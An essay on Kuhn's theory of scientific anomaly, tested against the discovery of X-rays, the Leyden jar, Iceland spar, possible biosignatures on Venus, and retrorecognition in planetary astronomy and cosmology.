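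Röntgen's second argument was that every kind of cathode ray that physicists had examined bent noticeably in a magnetic field, and X-rays did not. However, when he used a magnet to move the cathode rays inside the tube, the X-rays came from the new spot where the cathode rays struck the glass. He concluded that cathode rays produce X-rays at the glass, but that the two are different.

Röntgen followed up smaller surprises in the same way. Denser materials generally blocked the rays better, but when he compared sheets of metal that weakened the rays equally, the aluminium had to be about 200 times as thick as the platinum. Platinum is only about eight times as dense, so density could not be the whole explanation. When he took a photograph through a laboratory door, the plate showed light strips he could not explain. According to Glasser, he dismantled the door and found that strips of white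 lead held its panels together.

On 28 December Röntgen handed his paper to the president of the Würzburg Physical-Medical Society. At the end he tentatively suggested that the rays were longitudinal waves, which vibrate along their direction of travel as sound does, in the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. He was wrong, since X-rays are transverse waves like light, with a much shorter wavelength. Kuhn says only that X-rays emerged in Würzburg between 8 November and 28 December, so he evidently did not require Röntgen to have the right theory. By 28 December Röntgen could describe how the rays behaved well enough for anyone with a tube and a screen to find them.

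### The near misses

Cathode-ray tubes were common in European laboratories by the 1890s. As Kuhn points out, a number of physicists must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. A few apparently noticed something, though the evidence is uneven.

The weakest evidence concerns William Crookes, the English scientist after whom physicists named a common type of tube. Kuhn writes in a footnote that unaccountably fogged photographic plates had led Crookes toward the discovery. This is hearsay, since Kuhn heard it from the physicist George Thomson, who was three years old in 1895. It is plausible, because Röntgen warned his readers not to leave unexposed plates near a tube, even in their box. But fogged plates alone would not show how Crookes interpreted them.

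Kuhn also mentions an investigator who saw the glow before Röntgen and "to his subsequent chagrin, discovered nothing at all". Kuhn does not name him and cites only a footnote in E. T. Whittaker's history of theories of the ether and electricity. This would be the closest parallel to Röntgen's case, since both men saw the same effect, but Kuhn does not describe the investigator's apparatus. A fluorescent screen normally glows beside an uncovered tube, so we would need to know whether he had covered the tube, and how far away the screen was, to tell whether he ignored an anomaly or never saw one.

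There is much better evidence for a photograph that Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings made in Philadelphia on 22 February 1890. Goodspeed had graduated in physics from Harvard with high honours and was an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Jennings, a photographer, had taken pictures of lightning, which the two were comparing with artificial discharges. Uwe Bosch of the German Röntgen Museum tells the story in *Verpasste Lorbeeren oder der erste Strahlenunfall der Geschichte vor 125 Jahren* (2015; roughly, "missed laurels, or the first radiation accident in history, 125 years ago").

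That evening Goodspeed and Jennings placed coins and brass weights on photographic plates and photographed sparks around them. Afterward, Goodspeed fetched some Crookes tubes from his collection and showed Jennings how they glowed. Unexposed plates still lay nearby, with two coins on or near them. T. L. Walden, quoted in PhotoSeed's *Heels of Progress* (2012), wrote in the journal *Radiology* that the coins were either left over from the experiments or Jennings's trolley fare.

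A few days later Jennings developed the plates and found round shapes on one of them, overlaid with traces of sparks and quite unlike the images on the others. Neither man could explain the shapes, though they wondered about a manufacturing fault, and Goodspeed put the negative away with some other odd plates. When he heard of Röntgen's discovery in 1896, he took it out, repeated the experiment with the same apparatus and tubes, and got comparable results. The George Eastman Museum's *[X-ray of tokens]* is a later print of the image. Jennings wrote on the back that it was the first X-ray print.

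They described what they had thought in 1890 after they knew the answer, so their account may be a little tidier than what happened. Still, neither man tried to benefit from it. Goodspeed claimed no credit in 1896, and in 1929 he wrote to Glasser about "our laxity in not following the matter up".

Glasser says that Lenard and another German physicist, Eugen Goldstein, had also made similar observations and forgotten them, but he doesn't say what they saw. If he is right, Lenard failed to recognise rays that travelled much further in air than the cathode rays whose range he had measured.

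### Why a firm expectation was not enough

Kuhn did not quite claim that precise expectations are sufficient, since the person who has them must also be able to recognise that something has gone wrong. The near misses with X-rays therefore don't contradict his claim that expectations are necessary. They do cast doubt on the idea that a more precise paradigm is a more sensitive indicator of anomaly, because the people who missed X-rays belonged to much the same scientific community as Röntgen, and one of them, Lenard, knew the relevant numbers better than anybody.

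Glasser credits the discovery to Röntgen's keen observation and critical judgement. He quotes Münsterberg, a Harvard philosopher, who remarked soon afterward that lucky accidents happen constantly and that "only the Galvanis and Roentgens are few". This may be right, but Glasser admired Röntgen, and it is easy to call someone a keen observer once he has succeeded.

The difference in apparatus is a more concrete explanation. Röntgen's screen lit up at each discharge, so he could switch the coil off and on, move the screen, or put a book in the way, and see the result immediately. Goodspeed had a single negative, which reached him days later. He had other strange plates in his collection and had just spent an evening deliberately making pictures of coins. In the ratio of departure to expected spread, his spread was therefore wide, and one more odd picture of coins did not depart far from what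 a photographic plate might do. Röntgen expected complete darkness and could check for it as often as he liked.

Two physicists can have the same training and similar tubes but different expectations when an anomaly appears. Because Röntgen had covered his tube and darkened the room, he could use his general knowledge of light and cathode rays to make a definite prediction about one sheet of paper. Goodspeed also knew physics, but he had no comparable prediction about his plates because he wasn't testing anything with them when the tube was on. This supports Kuhn's argument about precision but weakens his argument about shared paradigms, which cannot by themselves explain why one member of a community noticed and the others did not.

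Röntgen was new to cathode-ray experiments, but he knew the physics. He had read Lenard closely enough to compare cathode rays with X-rays property by property. If he had been ignorant of cathode rays and simply lucky, he would be a counterexample to the claim that sharper expectations reveal more.

### No theory forbade X-rays

In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn admits that the theories of 1895 could not have predicted X-rays but did not obviously rule them out. Not all physicists yet accepted Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, and the particle theory of cathode rays was one of several speculations. Physicists already accepted visible, infrared and ultraviolet radiation, and Kuhn asks why they did not welcome X-rays as one more kind, as chemists welcomed a new element that filled a gap in the periodic table.

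Kuhn argues that X-rays violated expectations built into laboratory practice. Physicists who used cathode-ray equipment in the standard way had assumed, consciously or not, that they knew what it emitted. If Röntgen's tube produced X-rays, theirs did too, so they would have to shield several kinds of familiar apparatus with lead and redo experiments that hadn't controlled for the rays. Kuhn classes their assumption with the one behind the nitric oxide test.

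Kuhn infers these hidden expectations largely from how shocked people were, and his leading example is Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of the day. He writes that Kelvin at first pronounced X-rays "an elaborate hoax". He cites Silvanus Thompson's *Life of Lord Kelvin* (1910), which says in a single sentence that when news of the discovery came out at the end of 1895, Kelvin was "entirely sceptical" and regarded it as a hoax. Thompson knew Kelvin and was an early enthusiast for X-rays, so he may well have heard something of the kind. But he gives no source, and the word "elaborate" is Kuhn's.

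Two of Kelvin's letters make the story look doubtful, or at least exaggerated. On 6 January 1896 he thanked Röntgen for the paper and nine photographs, which he had examined "with great interest". On 17 January he wrote again to explain that he had seen only the photographs when he sent the first letter. Having now read the paper, he was "very much astonished and delighted", and he warmly congratulated Röntgen on a great discovery. The first letter may have been merely polite, and Kelvin may have suspected a hoax for a few days, but if so, reading the paper changed his mind. In May he had his left hand X-rayed, according to the Royal Society's *X-ray photograph of the hand of William Thomson* (William Thomson was Kelvin's original name).

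The anecdote has grown in the retelling. Times Higher Education (1995) repeated it as fact on the centenary of the discovery of X-rays, and Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) prints a supposed prediction by Kelvin that "X-rays will prove to be a hoax", dated 1883, twelve years before the discovery.

Kuhn could also cite other evidence of disbelief. According to Siemens Healthineers' *Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen*, some scientists dismissed the first reports as a practical joke, and even Röntgen's friend Otto Lummer, a physicist in Berlin, seemed doubtful. But shock is poor evidence for what Kuhn wants to prove, because people who had never worked with cathode-ray tubes were shocked too. Glasser reports that *Punch* printed verses complaining about Röntgen's "graveyard humor", and that a New Jersey assemblyman introduced a bill to prohibit X-rays in opera glasses at theatres. Physicists may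 have been astonished, as anyone could be, by a photograph of the bones in a living hand.

### Does "paradigm" still mean anything here?

Kuhn's better evidence is the change in laboratory practice. Röntgen's warning about boxed plates is a small example, since boxing the plates had seemed an adequate precaution and no longer was. Anyone who had worked with plates near a tube now had a reason to recheck old results. The discovery affected even people who had no interest in X-rays, which distinguishes it from the discovery of another element. However, Kuhn does not name an experiment that anyone had to repeat.

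Calling all of this a paradigm is harder to justify. Schindler finds Kuhn's use of the word "doubly curious" because Kuhn writes of several paradigms, although a field is normally supposed to have one, and because the theories he mentions lacked the general acceptance that a paradigm has by definition. Cathode-ray research in 1895 resembled the study of electricity before the Leyden jar in that neither had a generally accepted theory.

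We can avoid this problem by taking the paradigm to be the assumptions behind the use of the apparatus, rather than the theory, but this creates another problem. Every experimenter uses some apparatus, and Kuhn allows the assumptions behind its use to be unconscious. If such assumptions count as a paradigm, then every surprise in a laboratory automatically violates a paradigm, and no discovery could show that anomalies sometimes appear without a paradigm.

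The answer also treats two expectations as one, though they had opposite effects. Röntgen noticed the glow because he expected his cover to stop light and the air to stop cathode rays. The broader assumption that physicists already knew everything a tube emits helped nobody notice X-rays, and it probably made them harder to find, because someone who holds it will blame a strange image on a faulty plate, as Goodspeed and Jennings were inclined to do. Kuhn uses the broader assumption to explain why the discovery disturbed other physicists. He may be right, but the assumption doesn't explain how Röntgen made the discovery.

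A historian can keep the idea of an instrumental expectation from becoming empty by counting only expectations that can be documented independently of the surprise, for example from published measurements or from the instructions and precautions that experimenters followed. The expectation should also be specific enough to make clear which observation would violate it. Lenard's absorption figures document such an expectation, and so does the wrapping around Röntgen's tube, which would have been pointless if he had not expected it to keep the light in. The evidence is weaker for the belief that nothing else comes out of a cathode-ray tube, because Kuhn quotes nobody who held it and infers it mainly from the shock that he then uses it to explain.

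## The Leyden jar, 1745 to 1746

Kuhn's third example comes from a field that he thought did not yet have a paradigm. The Leyden jar was the first capacitor, a device that stores electric charge on two conductors separated by an insulator. The earliest version was a glass vessel of water with a wire or nail dipping into it. The experimenter held the glass in one hand, touched the wire to an electrostatic generator (a machine that produces charge by friction), and then touched the wire with the other hand. The shock could stun an arm and shoulder.

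In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn writes that several theories of electricity competed at the time, and that none explained the whole range of electrical effects well. The encyclopedia essay *Sparks and Lightning* describes somewhat more agreement. It says that in 1745 the French physicist Jean-Antoine Nollet published a theory that explained attraction and repulsion by two opposing currents of electrical fluid, and that until 1752 this theory had wider support than any earlier one. That is still less than general agreement, and Nollet's theory could not account for the jar.

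Experimenters agreed much more about procedure. In the 1730s Charles Dufay, a chemist at the Academy of Sciences in Paris, concluded that any body can become electric by contact with an electrified one if it rests on a thick insulating support, which keeps the charge from escaping to the ground. According to Jardim and Guerra's history of how electrical knowledge circulated, *República das Letras, Academias e Sociedades Científicas no século XVIII* (2017), his contemporaries called this "Dufay's rule", and it guided much of the research that followed. The rule did not specify what electricity was, so a supporter of any theory could follow it.

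### Kleist and Cunaeus

Ewald von Kleist was a lawyer and the lay dean of a cathedral chapter in Cammin, a small town in Pomerania. He wanted bigger sparks from his generator and believed they would grow with the mass of the body he electrified. Georg Bose, a professor at Wittenberg, had described how to draw "electric fire" from water in a glass vessel, and water was a convenient way to add mass.

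Jardim and Guerra say that Kleist first insulated the vessel carefully, as Dufay's rule required, and stored no charge. Later he found that he could carry an apparatus several steps from the generator and still get sparks, but, to his surprise, only when he held it in his hand. They describe the apparatus as a wooden spool with a nail in it. That description must be incomplete, because without glass the charge would have run through his hand into the ground. Sawicki (2018), in *Kleist vs. Musschenbroek*, describes a glass vessel of water with Kleist's hand tight around the outside, and gives the date as 11 October 1745.

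In Leiden, the physics professor Pieter van Musschenbroek and his colleague Jean Allamand were also trying to store electricity in water. They too insulated their vessel and failed. Andreas Cunaeus, a lawyer who liked to visit the laboratory, then tried the experiment himself. Jardim and Guerra, who rely here on John Heilbron's *Electricity in the 17th and 18th Centuries* (1979), say that Cunaeus did not know Dufay's rule. He held the bottle in his hand while charging it and got the shock.

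The sources disagree about who discovered the effect and where. Sawicki puts the event in Musschenbroek's laboratory in January 1746, but he also quotes a 1751 book by Nollet, which reports a letter from Allamand saying that Cunaeus discovered the effect by chance at home, while amusing himself with experiments he had admired at the laboratory. A letter sent from The Hague to the Royal Society on 4 February 1746 credits Allamand instead. The passage from Nollet confirms that Cunaeus was an amateur and made the discovery by accident, but it doesn't mention Dufay's rule, so historians seem to have inferred that he didn't know it. That inference is reasonable, because someone who knew the rule would probably have put the bottle on an insulating stand.

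### Why the jar needed a hand

A capacitor's capacitance is the amount of charge it holds per volt. For two conductors on either side of a thin sheet of glass,

*C = κ ε₀ A / d*

where *A* is the area that the conductors share, *d* is the thickness of the glass, *ε₀* is a constant of 8.85 picofarads per metre, and *κ* is a property of the glass, about 5. In the first jars, the water was one conductor and the experimenter's hand was the other.

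If the hand covers 100 square centimetres of glass 2 millimetres thick, the capacitance is about 220 picofarads. A fist-sized body of water far from any other conductor has a capacitance of only about 5 or 6 picofarads. At the same voltage, the jar in the hand therefore holds roughly forty times as much charge and releases roughly forty times as much energy.

The ground matters because the hand has to acquire a charge opposite to the water's. If the water becomes positive, it drives positive charge out of the hand, through the body and into the earth. The negative charge left on the hand attracts the positive charge in the water, which lets the water take on more. When the experimenter stands on an insulator, the displaced charge cannot reach the earth, and the jar stores much less.

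National MagLab's *Leyden Jars* explains that the two charges are equal and opposite and stay in place until something connects them. A charged jar therefore has no more electricity in total than an uncharged one, which is why Kuhn remarks that the fluid is not really stored in the jar. The University of Flensburg's *Leyden Jars* reports that experimenters soon replaced the hand with a metal coating and the water with metal filings or foil.

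Dufay's rule was correct for a single charged body. In the jar, the glass already insulated the water, but many researchers thought that electricity could pass through thin glass, so they also insulated the outside of the jar. This cut off the only path by which the outer surface could acquire its charge.

### What the rule hid and what it revealed

The usual story is largely right that ignorance of the rule produced the effect and knowledge of the rule made it astonishing. Kleist is an exception to the first part. He knew the rule and had followed it, but he broke it when he picked up the apparatus to carry it across a room, and that produced the effect.

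The second half is harder to show for Leiden, because a violent shock is startling whatever the victim believes about insulation. The force of the shock impressed Musschenbroek, who wrote to the French scientist René de Réaumur about a "new but terrible experiment" and advised him never to try it (the website Awesome Stories reprints the passage from Heilbron). Someone unfamiliar with electrical machines would have felt the same pain but would not have known that sparks were normally much weaker. Cunaeus had at least watched enough experiments to know that.

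Kleist's case is better evidence that the rule itself caused surprise, because he was puzzled that the effect depended on his hand. This dependence conflicted with a specific expectation. Cunaeus produced the effect and certainly noticed it, but if he did not know the rule, he could not have recognised that conflict until somebody told him about it.

The rule may also have kept other people from seeing the effect. Kleist wrote to scholars in Berlin, Halle, Leipzig and Danzig, and *The shocking start to the electrical age*, in Chemistry World, reports that none of them could reproduce it. Sawicki says the physics society in Danzig tried as soon as it received Kleist's letter of 28 November and failed, but succeeded on 5 March 1746 after exchanging further letters with him. Many historians have blamed Kleist's unclear writing. Sawicki admits that Kleist wrote less well than Musschenbroek, but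 thinks the main obstacle was that the experiment contradicted the knowledge of the day. Both could be true, because readers fill the gaps in a vague description with standard practice, which was to insulate the vessel.

News of the Leiden experiment spread much faster than news of Kleist's. Musschenbroek wrote to Réaumur on 20 January 1746, and by April Nollet had repeated the experiment and sent the shock through 180 guardsmen holding hands at Versailles. Musschenbroek was a famous professor and a friend of Nollet's, while Kleist was a provincial official. Both men reported the same effect, so the difference in speed had more to do with their standing than with anyone's expectations about electricity.

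### Was there a paradigm in the background?

Kuhn calls the jar a "theory-induced" discovery. He says the belief that electricity is a fluid led people to try to bottle it. He adds that speculative theories often lead to a discovery other than the one they anticipate, as happened here. The hope of storing electricity explains why people ran a wire into a vessel of water, but it gave them no reason to hold the vessel. According to Sawicki, later textbooks often wrongly present the Leiden experiment as a deliberate attempt to build a capacitor.

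The case is a problem for Kuhn's broader claim that anomaly appears only against the background of a paradigm. He says in the same chapter that the failures of the competing electrical theories produced several anomalies that preceded the jar. He also says that Franklin's experiments with the jar provided the first full paradigm for electricity. If so, electrical research had anomalies before it had a paradigm.

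A defender of Kuhn could reply that he used "paradigm" broadly enough to include standard procedures, so Dufay's rule would count. The rule was at least a well-documented expectation, published years before the jar and specific enough for Kleist to see that he had violated it. But one rule shared by rival schools is much less than the agreed framework whose absence, for Kuhn, defines the period. It is simpler to say that Kleist needed a firm expectation, which he shared with other experimenters, but not an agreed theory.

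Other kinds of expectation, such as a repeated regularity or a tentative hypothesis, can also make anomalies visible. An unusually strong spark stands out when people know how strong sparks usually are. Kleist thought that more mass would give bigger sparks. On that view, a bare hand around the glass should have made no difference or weakened the sparks.

### Experiments that look for rules

In *Entering New Fields* (1997), the historian Friedrich Steinle calls research of this kind *exploratory experimentation*. Researchers vary many conditions one at a time to find out which are essential to an effect and which only modify it. They are looking for stable rules, and often for the concepts in which to state them. Steinle thinks this typically happens when a field has no well-formed theory, or when its existing concepts have become unreliable. Each variation has a purpose, so the work is far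 from random.

Dufay's discovery of two kinds of electricity is one of Steinle's examples. Dufay had found that an electrified body attracts an unelectrified one, electrifies it, and then repels it. He used a rubbed glass tube to keep a piece of gold leaf floating in the air, then brought a piece of rubbed copal, a resin, near it. Under his rule, the electrified resin should have repelled the electrified leaf, but it attracted the leaf instead.

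Dufay tried other substances and found that they fell into two groups, one including glass, gems, hair and wool, and the other including amber, gum-lac and silk. Bodies in the same group repelled each other, and bodies in different groups attracted each other. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell, in *Laws of Electric Phenomena*, quotes Dufay's remark that he came upon this principle by "chance".

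Kuhn could easily answer the word "chance" by saying that the copal surprised Dufay because it broke a rule he had worked hard to establish. He would concede a good deal by saying so, because the rule came from Dufay's own recent experiments and summarised what bodies did, without an agreed account of why. The distinction between conductors and insulators began in a similar way, when Stephen Gray in England noticed, as Whewell puts it, that a support worked because it was made of silk.

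A better Kuhnian reply is that perhaps researchers in a field without a common theory can find anomalies but have trouble getting anyone else to care about them. Whewell comments that the discovery of the two electricities did not attract the attention it deserved. Kleist's unsuccessful letters would also fit this explanation, though the rapid success of Musschenbroek's would not.

### Hacking on observation before theory

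The philosopher Ian Hacking made a more general argument in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), distinguishing two versions of the claim that theory must come before experiment. The weak version requires only that experimenters have some ideas about nature and their apparatus, which hardly anyone would deny. The strong version says that an experiment is significant only if it tests a theory about the phenomenon in question. Hacking rejected the strong version because he thought much fundamental research comes before any relevant theory.

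One of his examples is Erasmus Bartholin, a Danish scholar who in 1669 described a transparent crystal from Iceland, now called calcite. Objects seen through it appeared double, and when he turned the crystal, one image stayed still while the other moved around it. No theory of light led Bartholin to expect this. Christiaan Huygens published a geometrical account in 1690, but physicists did not understand polarisation, the underlying property of light, until the nineteenth century.

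But Bartholin did know the law of refraction, which relates the angle *i* at which light meets a surface to the angle *r* at which it continues inside:

*sin i = n sin r*

Here *n* is a constant for each material. If light strikes the surface head-on, *i* is zero, so *r* must also be zero and the light should go straight through. In calcite, half of the light does this, and the other half turns aside by about 6 degrees. Bartholin called the first refraction "usual" and the second "unusual", which shows that he was comparing the second with ordinary refraction.

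Kuhn could therefore claim the crystal as evidence for his side, since a precise law made the second image anomalous. Someone who had never heard of the law would still find a doubled page of print odd, but could not tell which image broke the law. But Kuhn also held that optics had no paradigm before Newton. In the chapter after the one on anomaly, he says that Newton's theory of colour began with the discovery that no existing "pre-paradigm" theory could explain the length of the spectrum. The crystal supports Hacking against the strong version and Kuhn on the value of precision, but it does not show that the precision has to come from a paradigm.

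### Searching for life without a theory of life

Nobody has a general theory of life. Biologists know only one example, life on Earth, and cannot tell which of its features other life would have to share. The philosopher Carol Cleland has therefore proposed that astrobiologists look for "potentially biological anomalies", things that resemble life in some ways and are hard to explain by known non-living processes, instead of checking other planets against a definition. She and the planetary scientist Paul Rimmer applied this proposal to Venus in *Ammonia and Phosphine in the Clouds of Venus as Potentially Biological Anomalies* (2022). They credit Kuhn with seeing that anomalies are central to discovery, but criticise him on two points.

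They find him unclear about when scientists can recognise an anomaly. Sometimes he suggests that a crisis is enough, and sometimes that a new paradigm must first replace the old one. They write that, on his account, commitment to a paradigm makes recognition difficult if not impossible. This is fair to part of his book, but it leaves out his claim that a precise paradigm helps scientists detect anomalies.

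They also think that he focused too much on fundamental theory. Scientists hold many *ancillary principles*, plausible beliefs that no basic law requires, and these can hide anomalies just as well. Biochemists, for instance, believed that only proteins could catalyze reactions in living things, until they found RNA that did so.

Cleland and Rimmer define an anomaly as something surprising within a widely accepted framework. They argue that many anomalies are things nobody had thought to predict, rather than failed predictions, which scientists see all the time and usually blame on a missing control or a badly understood condition. Their example is William Herschel's discovery of Uranus in 1781. Herschel was scanning the sky with a new telescope, not testing whether a particular object was a star, when he saw an object that had a disc and moved among the stars. He guessed it was a comet.

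This correction is useful if "prediction" means a hypothesis that someone sets out to test. But Herschel could not have picked out the disc without knowing what stars look like. That knowledge gave him a standing expectation, like Röntgen's confidence that black card stops light.

Cleland and Rimmer also argue that earlier astronomers catalogued Uranus as a star because they believed there were no planets beyond Saturn. Their evidence is that astronomers could confirm Herschel's report with the telescopes they already had. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because checking an object for motion is much easier once somebody has announced that it moves. Their best case is Pierre Lemonnier, who recorded Uranus on several nights within a few weeks without recognizing it as a planet.

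### Ammonia and phosphine on Venus

For Venus, the ancillary principle is that the atmosphere should be close to chemical equilibrium. Its clouds contain sulphuric acid, so hydrogen-rich gases such as ammonia and phosphine should not last long there. If they are abundant, something must keep replacing them. Cleland and Rimmer trace the principle to the belief that Venus is lifeless, because living things can keep an atmosphere out of equilibrium.

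In 1972 the Soviet probe Venera 8 carried a chemical indicator that changed colour during the descent, and its scientists took this as a sign of ammonia at 100 to 1,000 parts per million. Two years later other researchers dismissed the result, mainly because it was inconsistent with the other gases in the atmosphere. A better objection was that hot sulphuric acid might have changed the indicator's colour by itself, but according to Cleland and Rimmer the critics did not rely on it. Cleland and Rimmer suggest that the principle may have distracted people from examining the detector. In 1978 the American probe Pioneer Venus returned readings consistent with ammonia, but nobody reported them until a team reanalysed the data more than forty years later.

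Phosphine attracted far more attention. In 2020 a team that included Rimmer reported that two telescopes had detected its absorption line at 267 gigahertz. Other astronomers objected that the signal from one telescope did not hold up, that sulphur dioxide could have produced the line, and that other expected signs of phosphine were missing. Cleland and Rimmer reply that the signal from the second telescope passed several independent checks, though they acknowledge a dissenting analysis. They also argue that sulphur dioxide could explain the line only if there were more of the gas than other instruments measured at the time. As of 2022 they still called both detections tentative.

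If the phosphine is real, it may lie above the clouds, where ultraviolet light destroys it quickly. No known non-living process could replace it fast enough, and neither could life that produced it at the rates found on Earth. Cleland and Rimmer conclude that scientists should favour neither unfamiliar biology nor unfamiliar chemistry until there is more data, but allow that someone might reasonably prefer chemistry as the simpler hypothesis.

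Ammonia and phosphine stand out on Venus only because chemists have detailed expectations about what sulphuric acid does to them. Recognising the gases as anomalies does not require a theory of life. Researchers can tell that the gases conflict with the equilibrium principle, but they cannot say how improbable the conflict is, because nobody knows how much variety to expect from lifeless chemistry on a planet so unlike Earth.

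## Facts recognised as anomalies only after a new theory explained them

Röntgen's screen puzzled him as soon as it glowed, and Kleist saw at once that his sparks depended on his hand. Other facts are known to everyone in a field for centuries but puzzle almost nobody. Kuhn wrote that discovery begins with the awareness of anomaly, but Lightman and Gingerich argued in *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (1992) that this awareness sometimes comes last. They called this pattern *retrorecognition* and divided it into three steps.

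1. Scientists observe a fact while they hold some explanatory theory.
2. The theory gives no reason for the fact, but they ignore it, accept it as a given property of the world, or simply assume that it is true.
3. Someone proposes a new theory that explains the fact convincingly. Scientists then see that the old theory had left it unexplained.

Lightman and Gingerich define an anomaly as a fact that is unexpected and hard to explain within the existing framework. In practice they also count facts that were expected but unexplained, so their usage is looser than Kuhn's idea of an anomaly as a violated expectation.

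### The outer planets at their nearest

Mars, Jupiter and Saturn normally drift eastward against the stars, but sometimes each one stops, moves westward for a while, and then resumes its course. Astronomers have known since antiquity that this backward motion happens only around *opposition*, when the planet is opposite the Sun in the sky. Mars is also brightest then, and so presumably nearest to Earth.

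In Copernicus's system, this follows from geometry if the orbits are circles. Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, and Earth moves faster, so Mars appears to move backward when Earth overtakes it. At that moment Earth is directly between the Sun and Mars, so Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky and as close to Earth as it can get.

Claudius Ptolemy, in the second century, had put Earth at the centre. In his system each planet moves around a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travels around Earth on a larger circle. The planet appears to move backward when it reaches the bottom of the epicycle, where it is nearest to Earth. The Sun plays no part in this arrangement, so a planet could reach the bottom with the Sun in any direction. To match observations, Ptolemy had to assume that each outer planet moved around its epicycle at the rate that brought it to the bottom at every opposition.

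Modern figures show how much he assumed. The time a planet takes to go around the sky sets the speed of its large circle, and the time between oppositions sets the speed of its epicycle.

| Planet | Years to go around the sky | Years between oppositions | Turns per year on the two circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1.881 | 2.135 | 0.532 + 0.468 = 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 11.86 | 1.092 | 0.084 + 0.916 = 1.000 |
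| Saturn | 29.46 | 1.035 | 0.034 + 0.966 = 1.000 |

In Ptolemy's system, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn each move around a small circle, the epicycle, whose center moves around a larger one. His geometry would allow any pair of speeds for these two motions, yet for all three planets the speeds add up to one turn a year, the rate at which the Sun goes around the sky. In Copernicus's system they have to, because one speed is the planet's own rate around the Sun and the other is the rate at which Earth gains on it. Earth makes one turn a year and Mars makes 0.532, so Earth gains 0.468 of a turn each year and overtakes Mars every 2.135 years.

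According to Lightman and Gingerich, nobody called Ptolemy's assumption a problem until Gemma Frisius, an astronomer in the generation after Copernicus. In remarks printed in 1560, he complained that Ptolemy treated the planets' closeness at opposition as a "fact-in-itself", whereas Copernicus made it a "reasoned fact". He took both terms from Aristotle's logic. Earlier astronomers knew of the link with the Sun, because the Alfonsine tables of the early fourteenth century used it to predict the planets' positions.

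Those astronomers expected Mars to be nearest to Earth at opposition, and it always was, so no observation had violated their expectations. Gemma Frisius could see a weakness in the explanation only because he had a better one to compare it with.

### The flatness of the universe

The second example comes from the Big Bang model, in which the universe has been expanding since a hot, dense beginning and gravity slows the expansion. The outcome depends on a ratio that cosmologists call Ω (omega):

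*Ω = gravitational energy / kinetic energy of expansion*

Ω also equals the density of the universe divided by the density that would only just halt the expansion. The universe eventually collapses if Ω is greater than one and expands forever if it is less than one. A universe with Ω exactly one is called *flat*. When Lightman and Gingerich wrote, measurements gave about 0.1, and cosmologists were sure the true value lay between 0.1 and 10.

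That range sounds wide, but Ω moves away from one as the universe expands. A rock thrown upward shows why. Its kinetic and gravitational energies both shrink as it rises, but the difference between them stays constant, so it becomes larger in comparison with either. The equations of the Big Bang model behave in the same way. Rearranging the definition gives

*1/Ω − 1 = (kinetic energy − gravitational energy) / gravitational energy*

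The numerator is constant. While radiation dominated the early universe, the denominator fell in inverse proportion to the square of the universe's size. Once matter dominated, it fell in inverse proportion to the size.

If the universe grew by a factor of 10^28 in the first period and about 3,000 in the second, then 1/Ω − 1 has grown by a factor of 10^56 × 3,000, or 3 × 10^59. If Ω is 0.1 today, 1/Ω − 1 is 9 and must have started at about 3 × 10^−59. If Ω is 10 today, 1/Ω − 1 is −0.9 and must have started at about −3 × 10^−60. Either way, Ω began within a few parts in 10^59 of one. Lightman and Gingerich give the figure as one part in 10^59, counting from the earliest moment at which physicists think the initial conditions could have been set.

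Robert Dicke of Princeton University pointed this out in 1969, but for years few cosmologists thought it mattered. The Big Bang model works with any starting value, so no observation of Ω could contradict it. Margaret Geller, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, said that the flatness problem had always seemed to her "an argument of religion rather than an argument of science". She argued that no one can say what value was probable, because there is only one universe.

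In 1981 the physicist Alan Guth proposed that the very young universe went through a brief burst of extremely rapid expansion, which he called *inflation*. During inflation the density stays almost constant while the universe grows, so 1/Ω − 1 falls as the inverse square of the universe's size. Growth by a factor of 10^30 would make it smaller by a factor of 10^60, bringing almost any starting value of Ω extremely close to one.

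Guth still thought he needed a whole appendix to argue that the flatness problem was real, but opinion changed. Charles Misner of the University of Maryland recalled that he had not taken the problem seriously before inflation because he "couldn't see how to play with those equations". He later came to strongly prefer a flat universe. Marc Davis of Berkeley similarly said that inflation had made the problem tractable.

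Misner and Davis were recalling their views from about a decade earlier, in interviews published in 1990. Geller's remark, from the same book, shows that inflation had not converted everyone. Lightman and Gingerich acknowledge that neither inflation nor the legitimacy of the problem was universally accepted by cosmologists.

Geller's objection is good because the Big Bang model predicted neither a value for the initial Ω nor a range of likely values. Dicke was surprised because he thought such a fine balance was unlikely to be an accident, but he had no theory of how likely that accident was. Inflation gave cosmologists a mechanism that made the balance unsurprising, though it didn't supply that probability either. Many of them then decided that the balance should have surprised them earlier.

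### Why scientists let such facts pass

The other three examples come from geology, biology and physics. The coasts of South America and Africa fit together, but most geologists treated this as a curiosity until the late 1960s, when plate tectonics explained how continents could move. Naturalists who believed that a creator had fitted each animal to its surroundings had no good explanation for the webbed feet of upland geese, but according to Lightman and Gingerich, such cases went unrecognised as anomalies until Darwin proposed natural selection. Physicists verified to a few parts in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on, but they accepted this as a given until Einstein based general relativity on it.

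Lightman and Gingerich propose three causes of this late recognition, whose importance varies from case to case. Some anomalies are hard to recognise, as with Ptolemy's assumption. Scientists also tend to ignore a problem when they don't know how to solve it, which is roughly what Misner said he had done. The third cause is conservatism. Scientists have invested their training and reputations in the current theory, and psychologists have found that people dislike inconsistency among their beliefs. Once a new theory explains the awkward fact, it is "safe" to admit that the old theory failed to explain it.

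Lightman and Gingerich add that conservatism has some benefit, because a theory that scientists keep for a long time becomes clear enough to organise many facts. Kuhn defended normal science in a similar way. But he thought that a well-developed theory would eventually reveal its anomalies, while Lightman and Gingerich think that scientists may be so attached to a theory that they cannot see a fact as anomalous at all.

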